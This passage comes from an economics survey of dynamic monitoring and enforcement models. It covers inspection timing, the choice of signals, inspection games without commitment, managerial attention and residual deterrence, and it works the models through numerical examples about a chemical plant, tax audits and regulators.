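relative to shirking forever without inspections, since he may pass and carry on. The expected value of this loss must be at least U_0 − U_1. The loss from a very early inspection is barely enough, because he almost always passes it.

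For research, the need to space out inspections is another argument for a timetable, which remains optimal. For maintenance, it conflicts with the advantage of surprise. Ball and Knoepfle find that if λ_B exceeds λ_G only slightly, spacing matters more and a timetable is best. If the difference is large enough, the principal should leave the agent alone for a fixed period s after each inspection, where

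e^(−δs) = (λ_B − λ_G)/(λ_B − λ_G + δ).

At the end of the quiet period the regulator may inspect, and after that she inspects at random times at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues derived the same form for a regulator who values information. The regulator here values only compliance, and the quiet period avoids inspections that a recent shirker would probably pass.

Applied to the plant, Ball and Knoepfle's equations give the following costs, again in multiples of the cost of one inspection.

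| Rate at which neglect leaves traces | Best policy | Its cost | Cost of best timetable | Cost of constant random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | A visit every 20 months | 2.55 | 2.55 | 4.15 |
| 1 a year | No visits for 1.8 years, then a 68% chance of a visit, then random visits at 0.44 a year | 1.69 | 1.72 | 2.21 |
| 5 a year | No visits for 8 months, then a 14% chance of a visit, then random visits at 0.27 a year | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
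| Perfect inspections | Random visits at 0.24 a year | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.20 |

With perfect inspections, scheduled visits cost a third more than random visits at a constant rate. If a year of neglect leaves traces only 63% of the time (δ = 1), scheduled visits are cheaper, and the best mixed policy saves only another 2%. If δ is below about 0.74 a year, the regulator should not randomise. The case for surprise inspections of maintenance therefore depends on inspectors being able to detect past neglect reliably.

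### Traces that good work removes

All these results assume that traces are permanent. Diverted funds may leave a permanent gap in the accounts, but a restaurant can clean a dirty kitchen in a night. Ball and Knoepfle also let traces disappear at rate ρ while the agent works. If ρ is small and δ is large, the best policies generally stay the same, because the agent's best way to cheat was already to shirk until the inspection. If ρ is large, it becomes worthwhile for the agent to shirk at first and then work just before a scheduled visit, so that the traces may disappear in time.

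Their theorem for this case states that inspecting at a constant random rate is the only optimal policy if

ρ + λ_G ≥ δ + λ_B.

Under this condition, an agent who has already shirked has a stronger incentive to work than one who has not, because he may still be able to make up for the shirking. The distinction between research and maintenance then no longer determines whether scheduled or surprise inspections are cheaper. A high λ_G, which favoured scheduled inspections when traces were permanent, makes the condition easier to satisfy. A chemist who can catch up quickly on neglected work should therefore expect surprise inspections too.

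At the plant with δ = 1, the condition holds if traces disappear at a rate of at least 1.2 a year, or within ten months of good work on average. At a rate of 2 a year, random inspection requires 3.47 inspections, about twice as many as the best policy when traces are permanent, because the regulator has to inspect more often to find traces before they disappear.

The extension also helps to settle a disagreement about why randomising saves money. In the reputation model of Varas and colleagues, inspecting at a constant random rate was strictly cheaper than following a timetable if the regulator cared only about incentives. Ball and Knoepfle find that the two cost the same when inspections are perfect and there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns, and that a timetable is generally best when inspections are imperfect and traces are permanent. They attribute the earlier result to the model's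 special inspection technology, under which the agent's incentive to work at any moment does not depend on what he did before.

To test this explanation, consider a plant where shirking does not affect how long the project lasts, so that only the inspection technology matters. Suppose the operator discounts at 20% a year in either case, working is again worth $1.25 million and shirking $2 million, and shirking leaves traces at a rate of 1 a year. The costs are as follows.

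| Do traces disappear? | Longest gap under a timetable | Cost of timetable | Cost of constant random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.9 years | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| At a rate of 1 a year while he works | 21 months | 2.36 | 0.82 |

When traces can disappear, random inspection costs the same as before, but scheduled inspection becomes almost four times as expensive. The regulator has to schedule visits much closer together, because otherwise the operator could shirk right after a visit and remove the traces before the next one. The advantage of randomising therefore depends on the inspection technology, as Ball and Knoepfle argue.

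The result of Varas and colleagues holds more widely than this explanation suggests. In the reputation model, shirking makes a sound plant unsound at rate λ and effort makes an unsound plant sound at the same rate, so ρ = δ. This is the only case in which past conduct has no bearing on the incentive to work. Yet if shirking does not change the length of the project, Ball and Knoepfle's own theorem makes random inspection strictly optimal whenever ρ is at least δ, meaning that good work removes traces at least as fast as neglect creates them. Lazear's speeding patrols resemble an extreme case, since a driver who slows down leaves nothing for the police to find.

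A regulator's choice between scheduled and random inspections therefore depends on how quickly an agent can hide or repair the effects of neglect. If the agent can do so in days, as in a kitchen, a schedule encourages cleaning up just before each inspection. If the agent can't do so at all, the better choice depends on the length of the project and the reliability of inspections.

### When to hold a single review

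*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when a principal should review an agent if pay is capped and only one review is possible before the project ends. In the model, output rises with the agent's effort but also depends on luck, which follows a Brownian motion. The principal sees total output at the review and at the end, and can pay the agent at most M.

Without a cap on bonuses, the principal does not need a review. She can promise an enormous bonus for a final result so good that a shirker would almost never achieve it, and her expected cost is little more than paying the agent for his effort. A cap rules out such bonuses, and the prospect of continuing on good terms can then serve as an additional reward. The principal already has to leave the agent some expected gain to make him work after the review. If she makes that gain depend on the review, the same money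 also motivates his earlier work.

Cetemen and colleagues find that the best contract sorts review results into at most four groups. After a poor result, the principal ends the project and pays nothing. After a mediocre result, the agent continues but must meet a difficult final target to earn his bonus. After a good result, the target is easier. After an exceptional result, he may receive the full bonus at once and stop working. The principal then gives up the output he would still have produced, because she has no other way to reward him further.

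A later review is more informative because more output has accumulated and luck matters relatively less, but it leaves less future work to offer as a reward. In one of the paper's examples, which can be read as an 18-month project, a year's work adds $1 million to expected output and costs the agent $600,000, and the bonus cannot exceed $2 million. The best time for the review is after 13 months, which raises the principal's expected profit from $195,000 to $239,000. If the cap is $5 million instead, a review on any date lowers her profit, so she should judge only the final result.

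Very early reviews are harmful even under the tight cap, because a few weeks of output provide almost no evidence about effort. Cetemen and colleagues conclude that short probationary periods must serve another purpose, such as finding out whether a new employee suits the job. A well-timed review can also motivate effort when a final bonus alone cannot. In the example, the agent can be motivated to work throughout without a review only if the cap is at least $1.96 million, but with a review the cap can be slightly lower.

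The principal may also gain by drawing the review date at random and keeping it secret. She can then combine late reviews, which give her more information, with early ones, which leave more work to offer as a reward. The agent has to choose his initial effort without knowing which he will face.

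## Choosing what the monitor looks for, 1991 to 2026

In the models so far, the principal chooses only when to inspect. In practice she often also chooses what an inspection can reveal. In an example from Wong, a head teacher can check whether a teacher arrives on time or sit in on a lesson, and during the lesson she can look for well-prepared examples or for obvious errors. Economists call a signal good news if it arrives faster when the agent works, and bad news if it arrives faster when he shirks. A sales team's new orders are good news in this sense, and accidents at a plant are bad news. Good news motivates an agent only if someone can reward him for it, and bad news motivates him only if he has something to lose.

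### Partners who see the same news

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who cannot see each other's effort and have no principal to pay or fine them. The partners' only sanction is to stop cooperating, which hurts everyone.

Suppose two partners run the chemical plant. Each earns $1 million a year while both do their share of the work, and either can save $600,000 a year by neglecting his share. If they dissolve the partnership, neither earns anything more from it. If they could see each other's effort, the partnership would be worth $10 million to each at a 10% discount rate.

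Suppose first that their only signal is accidents, which happen at a rate of 0.1 a year if both work and 0.3 if one shirks. An accident then has to cost each partner $3 million on average, as it did for the contractor. The partners can draw lots after each accident and dissolve the partnership with a probability of 43%. The partnership is then worth $7 million to each, so a 43% chance of losing it costs each of them the necessary $3 million. The missing $3 million of value is lost to accidents that happen even if both always work, which cost each partner an average of $300,000 a year. In general, this yearly cost is the yearly gain from shirking divided by one less than the likelihood ratio. Here an accident is three times as likely when one partner shirks, so the cost is $600,000/2.

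Now suppose that their only signal is new orders, which arrive twice a year on average if both work and never if either shirks. An order is conclusive evidence of work, but it is useless to partners who see each order as it comes in. They already cooperate, which is the best they can offer each other, so they cannot reward an order and can deter shirking only by punishing days without one. A day's shirking saves a partner $1,644 and raises the chance of a day without an order from 99.5% to 100%. To deter him, each day without an order would have to cost him $300,000. Partners who each earn $2,740 a day cannot sustain that penalty, so cooperation collapses.

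The partnership can survive if the partners look at the orders less often. Suppose neither partner sees the orders until a bookkeeper reports them at the end of the year. If both work, the chance of a year without any orders is only 13.5%. Dissolving the partnership with a probability of 36% after such a year is enough to deter shirking, and the partnership is then worth $6.85 million to each partner. With reports every six months, it is worth only $3.85 million to each, and with quarterly reports, no agreement of this kind works.

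If partners observe each other perfectly, lowering the interest rate has the same effect as letting them change their actions more often or giving them information sooner. Pearce and colleagues show that when monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps the partners cooperate, but faster information can hurt them. Getting bad news faster can also hurt patient partners, because a report that covers a longer period lets them overlook a single accident and react only to a cluster of accidents, which is stronger evidence of shirking.

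Accidents can still motivate partners who watch constantly, because even one accident is fairly strong evidence. Cetemen and colleagues likewise find that rare, informative events can motivate effort even over periods too short for a midterm review of fluctuating output.

### Evidence at a price

In Wong's model, the principal designs the signals and pays more for better ones. She commits in advance to a monitoring plan and an employment plan. The wage is fixed, and dismissal is the only penalty.

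Suppose the contractor who runs the plant now receives a fixed fee of $1.1 million a year. Safety work costs him $600,000 of it, so a job in which he always works is worth at most $5 million to him. Evidence against him arrives at rate λ if he works and at rate φ × λ if he shirks. The likelihood ratio φ measures how precise the evidence is. At φ = 1 it is worthless, and if φ is very large, it almost never appears against a contractor who is working. If the owner dismisses him as soon as such evidence arrives, he loses his continuation value W. He therefore works if

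λ × (φ − 1) × W ≥ g.

This is the momentary condition again, with the extra arrival rate caused by shirking in place of the detection rate.

Wong's leading example of a cost is relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far apart two probability distributions are. Monitoring then costs an amount per year proportional to

λ × (φ − 1 − ln φ).

The owner can satisfy the condition with many weak signals or a few strong ones. If she keeps λ × (φ − 1) at the required level of g/W, her cost is proportional to 1 − ln φ/(φ − 1), which rises from zero towards one as φ increases. Very weak signals cost almost nothing, but they arrive very often whether or not the contractor works, and she has to dismiss him when one does. With stronger signals she dismisses working contractors less often, but her monitoring costs more.

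The owner could also collect weak evidence and act only once she has enough of it. Wong describes a medical board that can look for strong evidence of malpractice and revoke a physician's licence when it finds some, or gather weak signs and suspend the physician when there are many. In the model, the first policy is better. Suppose the owner ran a weak check every month and never acted before the second one. She could instead toss a coin each month and, on heads, run a single check as informative as the two together. The contractor would have the same reason to work, but she would pay for the evidence later on average. He could also no longer learn halfway through how his record looked and use that to decide when to shirk. She should therefore keep combining weak checks into stronger ones until at least one possible result is strong enough for her to dismiss him at once. Suspending him instead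 would not help, because two parties with the same discount rate value a suspension exactly as they would a dismissal with some probability.

If the principal tosses the coin more and more often, with an ever smaller chance of a check each time, the informative checks follow a Poisson process. So the timing that Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed is her best choice here. Unlike in the partnership, more frequent opportunities to check do not harm her, because she can leave most of them unused.

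The principal looks for bad news because the agent's continuation value, W, then rises while no news arrives, as it does between accidents in the earlier contracts. As W rises, the threat of dismissal becomes stronger. If she looked for good news instead, W would fall between arrivals, and the agent would have less and less to lose from dismissal.

### Fewer and better signals over time

As long as no evidence arrives, W grows at a rate of (r + λ) × W minus the contractor's net income of $500,000 a year. With relative entropy costs, Wong's conditions for the best plan then have a simple solution. For the plant it is

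φ = (1 − W/11)/(1 − W/5),

with W in millions of dollars. The $11 million is what the job would be worth if he could shirk forever, and the $5 million is what it would be worth if he worked forever. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 when W is zero and grows without limit as W approaches $5 million.

Suppose a working contractor earns the owner $1 million a year before monitoring costs, and evidence is so expensive that she does best to start him at a W of $3 million. If no evidence against him arrives, the plan develops as follows.

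| Time in the job | W | Arrivals per year if he works | Arrivals per year if he shirks | Likelihood ratio | Monitoring cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3.0 million | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.8 | $514,000 |
| 3.3 years | $4.0 million | 0.07 | 0.22 | 3.2 | $672,000 |
| 7.7 years | $4.5 million | 0.03 | 0.16 | 5.9 | $812,000 |
| 20 years | $4.9 million | 0.005 | 0.13 | 28 | $1,023,000 |

When a contractor has more to lose, a smaller extra risk of dismissal is enough to keep him working, so the owner can look for evidence less often. Dismissing him by mistake also destroys more value, so it becomes worthwhile for the owner to pay for more precise evidence.

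As with downsizing after accidents, the penalty falls only on contractors who have been working. At the start, evidence against a working contractor arrives about once every four years. The plant's owner could almost eliminate these mistakes by buying near-conclusive evidence, but when W is $3 million this would cost about $1.9 million a year, nearly twice what the plant earns her. Wong therefore describes the best evidence as inconclusive.

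The mistakes become rare quickly enough for some contractors to stay forever. Under the best plan φ grows at a rate of g/W a year, and λ equals g/((φ − 1)W), so the chance of dismissal in a short spell is

λ × dt = dφ/(φ × (φ − 1)).

Over the whole future, a contractor who always works has a probability of 1 − 1/φ of never losing his job, which is 45% at the start. One who always shirks is certain to lose it eventually. After 20 years, 47% of contractors who always work would still have their jobs, compared with only 3% of those who always shirk. Wong notes that if the precision of the evidence had an upper limit, the principal would eventually dismiss everyone.

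Wong points out that real dismissals follow a similar pattern. Mincer and Jovanovic found in 1981 that the hazard rate of leaving a job falls with tenure, and that tenure explains half of the variation in job endings. This does not show that monitoring is the cause, because older theories explain the same pattern by workers searching for better jobs, or by both sides gradually learning whether a worker suits the job.

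If evidence becomes cheaper or the agent's work more profitable, the principal starts further along the same path. If evidence cost half as much, the owner would start the contractor at a W of $4.5 million, as if he had already served eight years under the old plan. The contractor's chance of never losing the job would rise from 45% to 84%.

At the original price of monitoring, the owner has to commit to the plan in advance, because after 20 years monitoring costs more than she earns from the contractor and she would like to dismiss him even without evidence. Wong finds that commitment is unnecessary if monitoring is cheap enough. The relationship is then always worth continuing, and the owner keeps to the plan because the contractor would stop working if she didn't.

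### Patience and the price of a signal

The plan earns the owner the equivalent of $141,000 a year, compared with $1 million if she could see the contractor's effort for free. In models with fixed signal quality, such losses shrink towards zero as the parties become more patient, because signals accumulated over a long period almost reveal the agent's effort.

Wong finds that this fails when the principal chooses the signals. If both parties become twice as patient, future employment matters twice as much to the agent relative to today's effort, so half as much evidence is enough to motivate him. The principal therefore monitors half as often. The plan takes twice as long, but the principal has acquired no more information by the end, and neither side gains.

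This conclusion depends on how Wong measures costs. The model multiplies revenue and wages by the discount rate, as is common in this literature, but not the cost of a signal. Greater patience therefore makes a signal more expensive relative to a year's revenue. If a signal instead costs the owner the same number of dollars at any discount rate, halving the rate has the same effect as halving the price of a signal. The owner's equivalent income then rises to $469,000 a year at a discount rate of 5% and to $885,000 at 1%, so patience brings her close to the first-best outcome. Wong's result is best read as showing that a principal who is free to monitor less will do so as patience rises, not that patience can never help her.

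### Trial periods

So far the contractor has had to work for as long as he has the job. Wong also considers a principal who can reward the agent by granting him tenure, which here means that the agent keeps his wage and never has to work again. Tenure would be worth $11 million to the contractor. W can now rise far above $5 million, so the contractor can lose more if he is dismissed.

The best plan then begins with a trial period of fixed length, during which the evidence again becomes more precise and less frequent. The principal may look for bad news, dismissing the agent if it arrives and granting him tenure if he reaches the end. Alternatively, she may look for good news, granting tenure as soon as it arrives and dismissing him if none has come by the end. With either kind of trial, she may also postpone the decision and look for both kinds of news at constant rates until one arrives.

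Wong calculated which plan is best under relative entropy costs. When the costs of effort and monitoring are high, the best plan is to look for bad news and eventually grant tenure. When they are low, the principal looks for bad news first and for both kinds later. Looking for good news first can be best if the agent initially has an attractive outside option, but a trial that ends in dismissal unless good news arrives was never the best plan.

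Wong compares these plans to careers in law firms, consulting and universities, where people are promoted or leave. The comparison fits universities only partly, because a department that dismisses lecturers who have not published enough is looking for good news, and that plan was never the best. The model also understates the cost of tenure. The principal loses the revenue a tenured agent no longer produces, but his wage does not enter her payoff, while a real employer would have to pay it for decades.

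### When the capacity to monitor is limited

Dai, Wang and Yang (2019), in *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring*, last revised in 2026, reach a different conclusion about agents who have little to lose. Their principal designs both monitoring and pay. She divides her limited monitoring capacity between looking for evidence that the agent worked, which she rewards, and evidence that he shirked, which she punishes. She looks only for evidence of work when his continuation value is low, and mainly for evidence of shirking once it is above a threshold.

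A simplified version of the plant shows why. Suppose the owner's staff can produce conclusive evidence at a total rate of 0.3 a year. If they look for shirking, the contractor risks losing W. When W is $4 million, using half their capacity deters him, because his expected loss from shirking is 0.15 × $4 million, or $600,000 a year. When W is $1 million, his expected loss is only $300,000 a year even if they use their full capacity, so he shirks. If they look for evidence of work instead, the owner can raise his W by $2 million each time they find it. This is worth $600,000 a year to him if he works, which is just enough to make him do so.

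Wong's principal would still look for bad news about an agent with the same $1 million at stake. She would acquire weak evidence that arrives 4.4 times a year if he works and 5 times if he shirks, and dismiss him when it first arrives. He would have only a 12% chance of keeping the job for good. Dai and colleagues' principal cannot do this, because her evidence is conclusive and she cannot obtain it more often than her capacity allows. Wong attributes the disagreement to this restriction, because conclusive bad news at a fixed rate is too infrequent to motivate an agent with little to lose.

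The models' different assumptions about pay probably matter as well. Dai and colleagues let the principal promise more pay after good news, whereas Wong fixes the wage, so the principal in her basic model can offer nothing better than continued employment. When Wong allows tenure as a reward, some of the best plans also involve looking for good news. A regulator with a few investigators, whose findings settle a case, is closer to the principal in Dai and colleagues' model, while an employer who can install any number of cheap sensors and adjust their sensitivity is closer to the one in Wong's.

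Dai and colleagues also find that the agent keeps working indefinitely only if he is productive enough. Both models assume that the principal monitors to motivate effort and can commit to her plan. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) instead study a principal who wants to tell good agents from bad and cannot commit. They find that when a bad agent's continuation value is low, she favours tests that can only fail an agent, and when it is high, she favours tests that can only pass him.

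## Inspectors who cannot commit to inspect, 1986 to 2024

In most of the models so far, the principal can commit to inspecting. A regulator who cannot commit is tempted to cancel her visits once the operator expects them and complies, so the operator has no reason to expect them.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) saw the same difficulty in taxation in *The Tax Compliance Game*. The American tax authority, the IRS, can announce how many returns it will audit. But once the returns are in, it will usually raise more revenue by departing from that policy, and taxpayers who know this will ignore the announcement. Graetz and his co-authors therefore assumed that the IRS decides whom to audit only after seeing the returns.

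### The one-shot inspection game

Suppose that each year the operator chooses whether to do the safety work and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. Neglect saves the operator $600,000. An inspection costs the regulator $20,000 and always exposes neglect. If it finds neglect, the operator loses $3 million, and the regulator has the plant repaired in time to avert expected harm of $400,000.

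No pair of definite choices is stable. If the regulator is certain to inspect, the operator does the work, but then she prefers not to inspect. If she is certain not to inspect, he neglects the plant, and then she prefers to inspect. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

The operator is indifferent if the chance of an inspection, p, times the penalty L equals his gain g. The regulator is indifferent if the chance of neglect, v, times the harm averted H equals the cost of an inspection c. Therefore

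p = g/L = $600,000/$3 million = 20%

v = c/H = $20,000/$400,000 = 5%.

The first equation is the momentary compliance condition holding with equality. The second has no counterpart in the models with commitment, where nobody shirks. The result does not require either party to randomize. If the regulator oversees many similar plants, the equilibrium can also mean that one operator in 20 neglects his plant and that she visits one plant in five.

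Because the inspector cannot commit, a plant costs her $20,000 a year on average, whether she pays for a visit or skips it and bears the expected harm (5% of $400,000). If she could commit to inspecting with a probability just above 20%, the operator would always do the work, and she would spend only about $4,000. The operator gains nothing from her inability to commit, since in equilibrium neglect is worth no more to him than compliance.

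| Case | Chance of inspection | Chance of neglect | Regulator's cost per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 5% | $20,000 |
| No commitment, penalty doubled | 10% | 5% | $20,000 |
| No commitment, inspection cost halved | 20% | 2.5% | $10,000 |
| Commitment | 20% | 0% | $4,000 |
| Commitment, penalty doubled | 10% | 0% | $2,000 |

### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

Doubling the penalty does not reduce neglect in the second row. If the chance of an inspection stayed at 20%, the operator would always comply when the penalty rose from $3 million to $6 million. The regulator would then stop inspecting, and the operator would start to neglect the plant again. In equilibrium, she inspects half as often and he neglects the plant as often as before. She saves $2,000 on visits but loses $2,000 because more neglect goes undiscovered. If she could commit to an inspection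 rate, the same increase would halve her costs, as in Becker's argument for large fines.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he distinguished deciding whether to go out without an umbrella from deciding whether to speed, because the police respond to what people do and the weather does not. Analysts who treat the police like the weather commit what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and they wrongly expect a larger fine to reduce speeding. If the game has only a mixed equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs alters the other player's behaviour. He applied the argument to crime in general in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

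The tax game shows that the effect of a fine depends on who benefits from it. Suppose that half of all taxpayers have high incomes and owe $10,000 more than the rest. Half of these high earners are always honest, and the other half are strategic and will report a low income if they expect to gain from it. An audit costs $1,000, the fine for cheating is $5,000, and taxpayers are indifferent to risk. According to the formulas of Graetz and colleagues, the IRS audits 67% of low-income returns, and 14% of strategic high earners cheat. If the fine doubles to $10,000, audits fall to 50%, as Tsebelis would expect, but cheating also falls, to 11%.

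Cheating falls because the IRS in this model maximises revenue, including fines. Each cheat it catches now brings in $20,000 instead of $15,000, so it is willing to audit when cheats are rarer. The same would happen at the plant if the regulator kept the penalty. Finding neglect would then be worth $3.4 million to her instead of $400,000, and the chance of neglect would fall from 5% to 0.6%. Doubling the penalty would reduce it to 0.3%.

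The tax game has other unexpected results. If the cost of an audit doubles to $2,000, the share of strategic high earners who cheat rises from 14% to 31%. The IRS still audits the same share of returns that report low income, but it receives more of them, so it carries out more audits. In the 1980s, the head of the IRS worried that fewer Americans were paying their taxes out of habit. In the model, doubling the share of strategic taxpayers does not change the total amount of cheating, because each of them cheats half as often. This last result holds only if the IRS can audit as many returns as it likes, and Graetz and colleagues warned against basing policy on it.

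Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, made two objections to the claim that penalties do not matter. The claim fails if the policy-maker moves first, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only for small changes in payoffs and for choices between separate options, such as inspecting or not. At the plant, for example, a $500,000 penalty would not deter neglect even if inspection were certain, so raising it to $700,000 would reduce the chance of neglect from 100% to 5%.

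The restriction to separate options matters because a regulator can usually vary how much she inspects, and additional inspections may cost more than the first ones. Suppose the cost of a further inspection rises with p, from $10,000 at 10% to $20,000 at 20%. Doubling the penalty still halves p, from 20% to 10%, but a further inspection then costs half as much, so a smaller chance of neglect is enough to justify it. The chance of neglect therefore falls from 5% to 2.5%.

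*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) adds the objection that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, least of all in tax evasion. In the tax game, for example, the taxpayer's fine is the government's revenue. Tsebelis answered his earlier critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two richer models, one in which both sides lack information about each other and one with more than two options. In both, higher penalties again changed only what the police did. The exact result still holds only if the enforcer cannot commit, does not profit from the fine and can inspect more at a constant cost. If any of these conditions fails, higher fines can reduce violations, though usually by less than they would if enforcers did not respond.

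In a 1990 exchange, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis also argued over whether a single meeting between two players is an adequate model. Bianco wanted a repeated game, and Ordeshook wanted more players. Repetition alone may change little. Dilmé and Garrett (2017, *Residual Deterrence*) note that if a regulator plays the inspection game against a new firm in every period, the equilibrium repeats the one-shot result and past convictions have no influence. Effort changes over time only if something carries over from one period to the next.

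### A manager whose attention lapses

A manager can recognise good work only if she understands it. Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, call this understanding attention and treat it as an asset that she can lose and restore. In their example, a chief operating officer learns enough about a division to recognise its director's good decisions. Later, other duties take up her time and she loses this understanding, but the director cannot see that she has.

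In the model, the manager loses her attention at rate γ and can restore it at any moment for a fixed cost C. While she is attentive, a worker who exerts effort a receives recognition at rate μ × a. Each recognition is worth b to him, whether as praise or as a bonus. He does not know whether she is attentive and assigns it a probability of x. Effort costs him a²/2, and he considers only his immediate reward, μ × x × a × b − a²/2. He therefore chooses

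a = μ × x × b,

so his effort is proportional to his belief that the manager is paying attention.

Recognition proves to him that she is attentive and raises x to one. If none comes for a short spell dt, two things reduce x. She may have lost her attention, which lowers x by γ × x × dt. The lack of recognition is also evidence in itself. An attentive manager would have given none with probability 1 − μ × a × dt, and an inattentive one with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the new belief is

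x × (1 − μ × a × dt)/(1 − x × μ × a × dt),

which is lower than x by about x × (1 − x) × μ × a × dt. The possibility that she has restored her attention works in the other direction. If she does this at rate n when inattentive, the belief changes over time at a rate of

dx/dt = −γ × x − x × (1 − x) × μ × a + (1 − x) × n.

If the worker could see whether the manager was attentive, she would restore her attention every time she lost it, provided that μ × b is at least (γ + r) × C, the yearly cost of keeping up her attention, made up of interest and expected repairs. But if he cannot see it, she cannot always restore it in equilibrium. If she always did, he would be certain of her attention and work at full effort with or without recognition, so she could save the cost without his noticing.

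Halac and Prat illustrate the equilibrium with γ = 1, μ = 1, b = 0.7, C = 0.09 and r = 0.01. If the unit of time is a year, the manager's attention lasts a year on average, and restoring it costs as much as the worker produces in about seven weeks at full effort. Solving their equations gives roughly the following path.

| Time since last recognition | Worker's belief that she is attentive | Rate at which she restores lost attention | Rate of recognition per year |
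|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 7 months | 52% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 26% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 17% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

For the first seven months, the manager does not invest, because effort is still high and a new recognition would raise it only a little. After that she sometimes invests, yet effort keeps falling. To see why, let G be what recognition is worth to her, that is, the gain from returning to the top of the table. She is indifferent between investing and waiting if

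μ × a × G = (γ + r) × C.

The left side must stay constant for her to remain indifferent. If her investment stopped the decline in effort as soon as she began, effort and G would both level off. Just before then, effort would have been higher and G almost the same, so investing would have been even more worthwhile and she would have started earlier. Effort must therefore keep falling after she begins. As it falls, even an attentive manager sees less good work to recognise, so she will invest only if each recognition becomes more valuable. It does, because the alternative is a further loss of effort. Eventually her investment must decline too, or the worker's low expectations would recover.

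The pattern disappears if the manager notices bad work instead. Suppose that an attentive manager catches faults at a rate of ν × (1 − a), where ν is a constant, and that each fault costs the worker a penalty. Her condition for indifference becomes

ν × (1 − a) × G = (γ + r) × C.

Now lower effort means more faults to catch, so a decline in effort makes attention more worthwhile even without the threat of further decline. Once she starts to invest, belief, effort and investment all stay constant. With ν = 1, a penalty of 0.7 and the other values as before, effort falls for about nine months to 39% of its initial level and stays there. With recognition of good work, effort is down to 17% of its initial level after five years.

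Halac and Prat expect recognition of good work to matter most in jobs that depend on innovation, and recognition of bad work to matter most in maintenance and quality control. The kind of news matters in their model because it determines whether the manager has a reason to keep watching, whereas in the partnership model of Pearce and colleagues it mattered because it determined how the partners could motivate each other.

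The decline in effort does not seem to depend on the model's assumption that the worker is short-sighted. When Halac and Prat solved the model numerically for a worker who plans ahead, he worked harder, partly to find out whether the manager was attentive, and she invested more, but effort followed the same pattern. The assumption of a fixed reward matters more. A manager who could raise the bonus over time might slow the decline, though Halac and Prat show that raising it cannot keep effort at the efficient level.

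### Deterrence that fades after a conviction

Offending often falls after a visible success by the authorities, even if they have already moved on, and later returns. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called the first effect residual deterrence and the second deterrence decay. Dilmé and Garrett explain both by the cost of starting to inspect. For example, to pursue privacy violations by large companies in the late 2000s, the US Federal Trade Commission first had to set up a forensics laboratory and hire experts.

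In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a regulator faces one new firm in each period. Firms differ in how much they gain from offending, and those with the largest gains offend if they think an inspection is unlikely. The regulator receives a reward of y for each conviction, such as prestige, a promotion or revenue. Dilmé and Garrett consider this realistic because prosecutors and police are often judged by the cases they bring. Inspecting costs c per period, and resuming after a pause costs an additional S. Firms hear only about convictions.

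Suppose that inspecting costs $20,000 a month, a conviction is worth $400,000 to the regulator, and she discounts at 1% a month. Without a cost of starting, 5% of firms offend, as in the one-shot game. Now let S be $200,000. While she is idle, her future is worth nothing to her, because in equilibrium she can do no better than to stay idle. To make her willing to start, the share of firms that offend, α, must satisfy

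S = −c + α × y + (1 − α) × δ × S,

where δ is her monthly discount factor, 0.99. She pays S to start and c for the first month. With probability α she wins a conviction, after which her position is worth nothing extra. Otherwise, she is ready to continue next month, which is worth S because it saves her the cost of starting again. Solving for α gives

α = (c + (1 − δ) × S)/(y − δ × S),

or 11%. This is the baseline to which offending returns whenever there has been no conviction for long enough.

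Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator was inspecting last month. In equilibrium she sometimes stops at that point, but because restarting is expensive, firms think it fairly likely that she has continued, and fewer than 5% of them offend. After each further month without a conviction, firms follow Bayes' rule and multiply the odds that she is still inspecting by 1 − α. Because α is low, this belief declines slowly and offending rises gradually. When offending reaches the baseline, an idle regulator becomes willing to start again, and she does so just often enough to keep it there.

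She keeps inspecting firms that she has just deterred to avoid paying S again when offending returns, and she may meanwhile catch one of the few remaining offenders. The same reasoning determines the length of the quiet period. Right after a conviction, she must be willing to stop, so the months of inspecting with little success must cost her as much as she would save by not having to restart. At $20,000 a month, it takes at least ten such months to use up $200,000.

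A higher cost of starting therefore makes deterrence last longer, but it also raises the baseline rate of offending. Dilmé and Garrett prove that if the regulator meets firms often enough, the rise in the baseline outweighs the longer deterrence, and offending increases on average. A long quiet period after a conviction can thus be a sign that the authority is slow to take up new cases. Dilmé and Garrett suggest making it easier for the authority to hire staff and keeping a research team that can turn quickly to new offences.

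Publicising every inspection can weaken deterrence. If firms in the example always knew whether the regulator inspected last month, 5% would offend after a month with an inspection and 55% after a month without one. The second figure is so high because her first inspection would alert firms even if it found nothing, so she will start only if the chance of a conviction in that month alone is high enough to justify c + S. When firms hear only of convictions, she can keep inspecting unnoticed until she catches someone. Publicising every inspection increases average offending if the regulator meets firms often enough, but can reduce it if she meets them less often.

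People may also give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. If a conviction only makes inspections seem more likely, convictions must become less frequent afterwards, because fewer firms offend and the regulator inspects no more than before. If the regulator really is more likely to be inspecting after a conviction, convictions may become more frequent even as offending falls. During a police crackdown in Georgetown, in Washington, arrests and fines rose sharply for six months while crime fell modestly, which is hard to explain by a bias alone.

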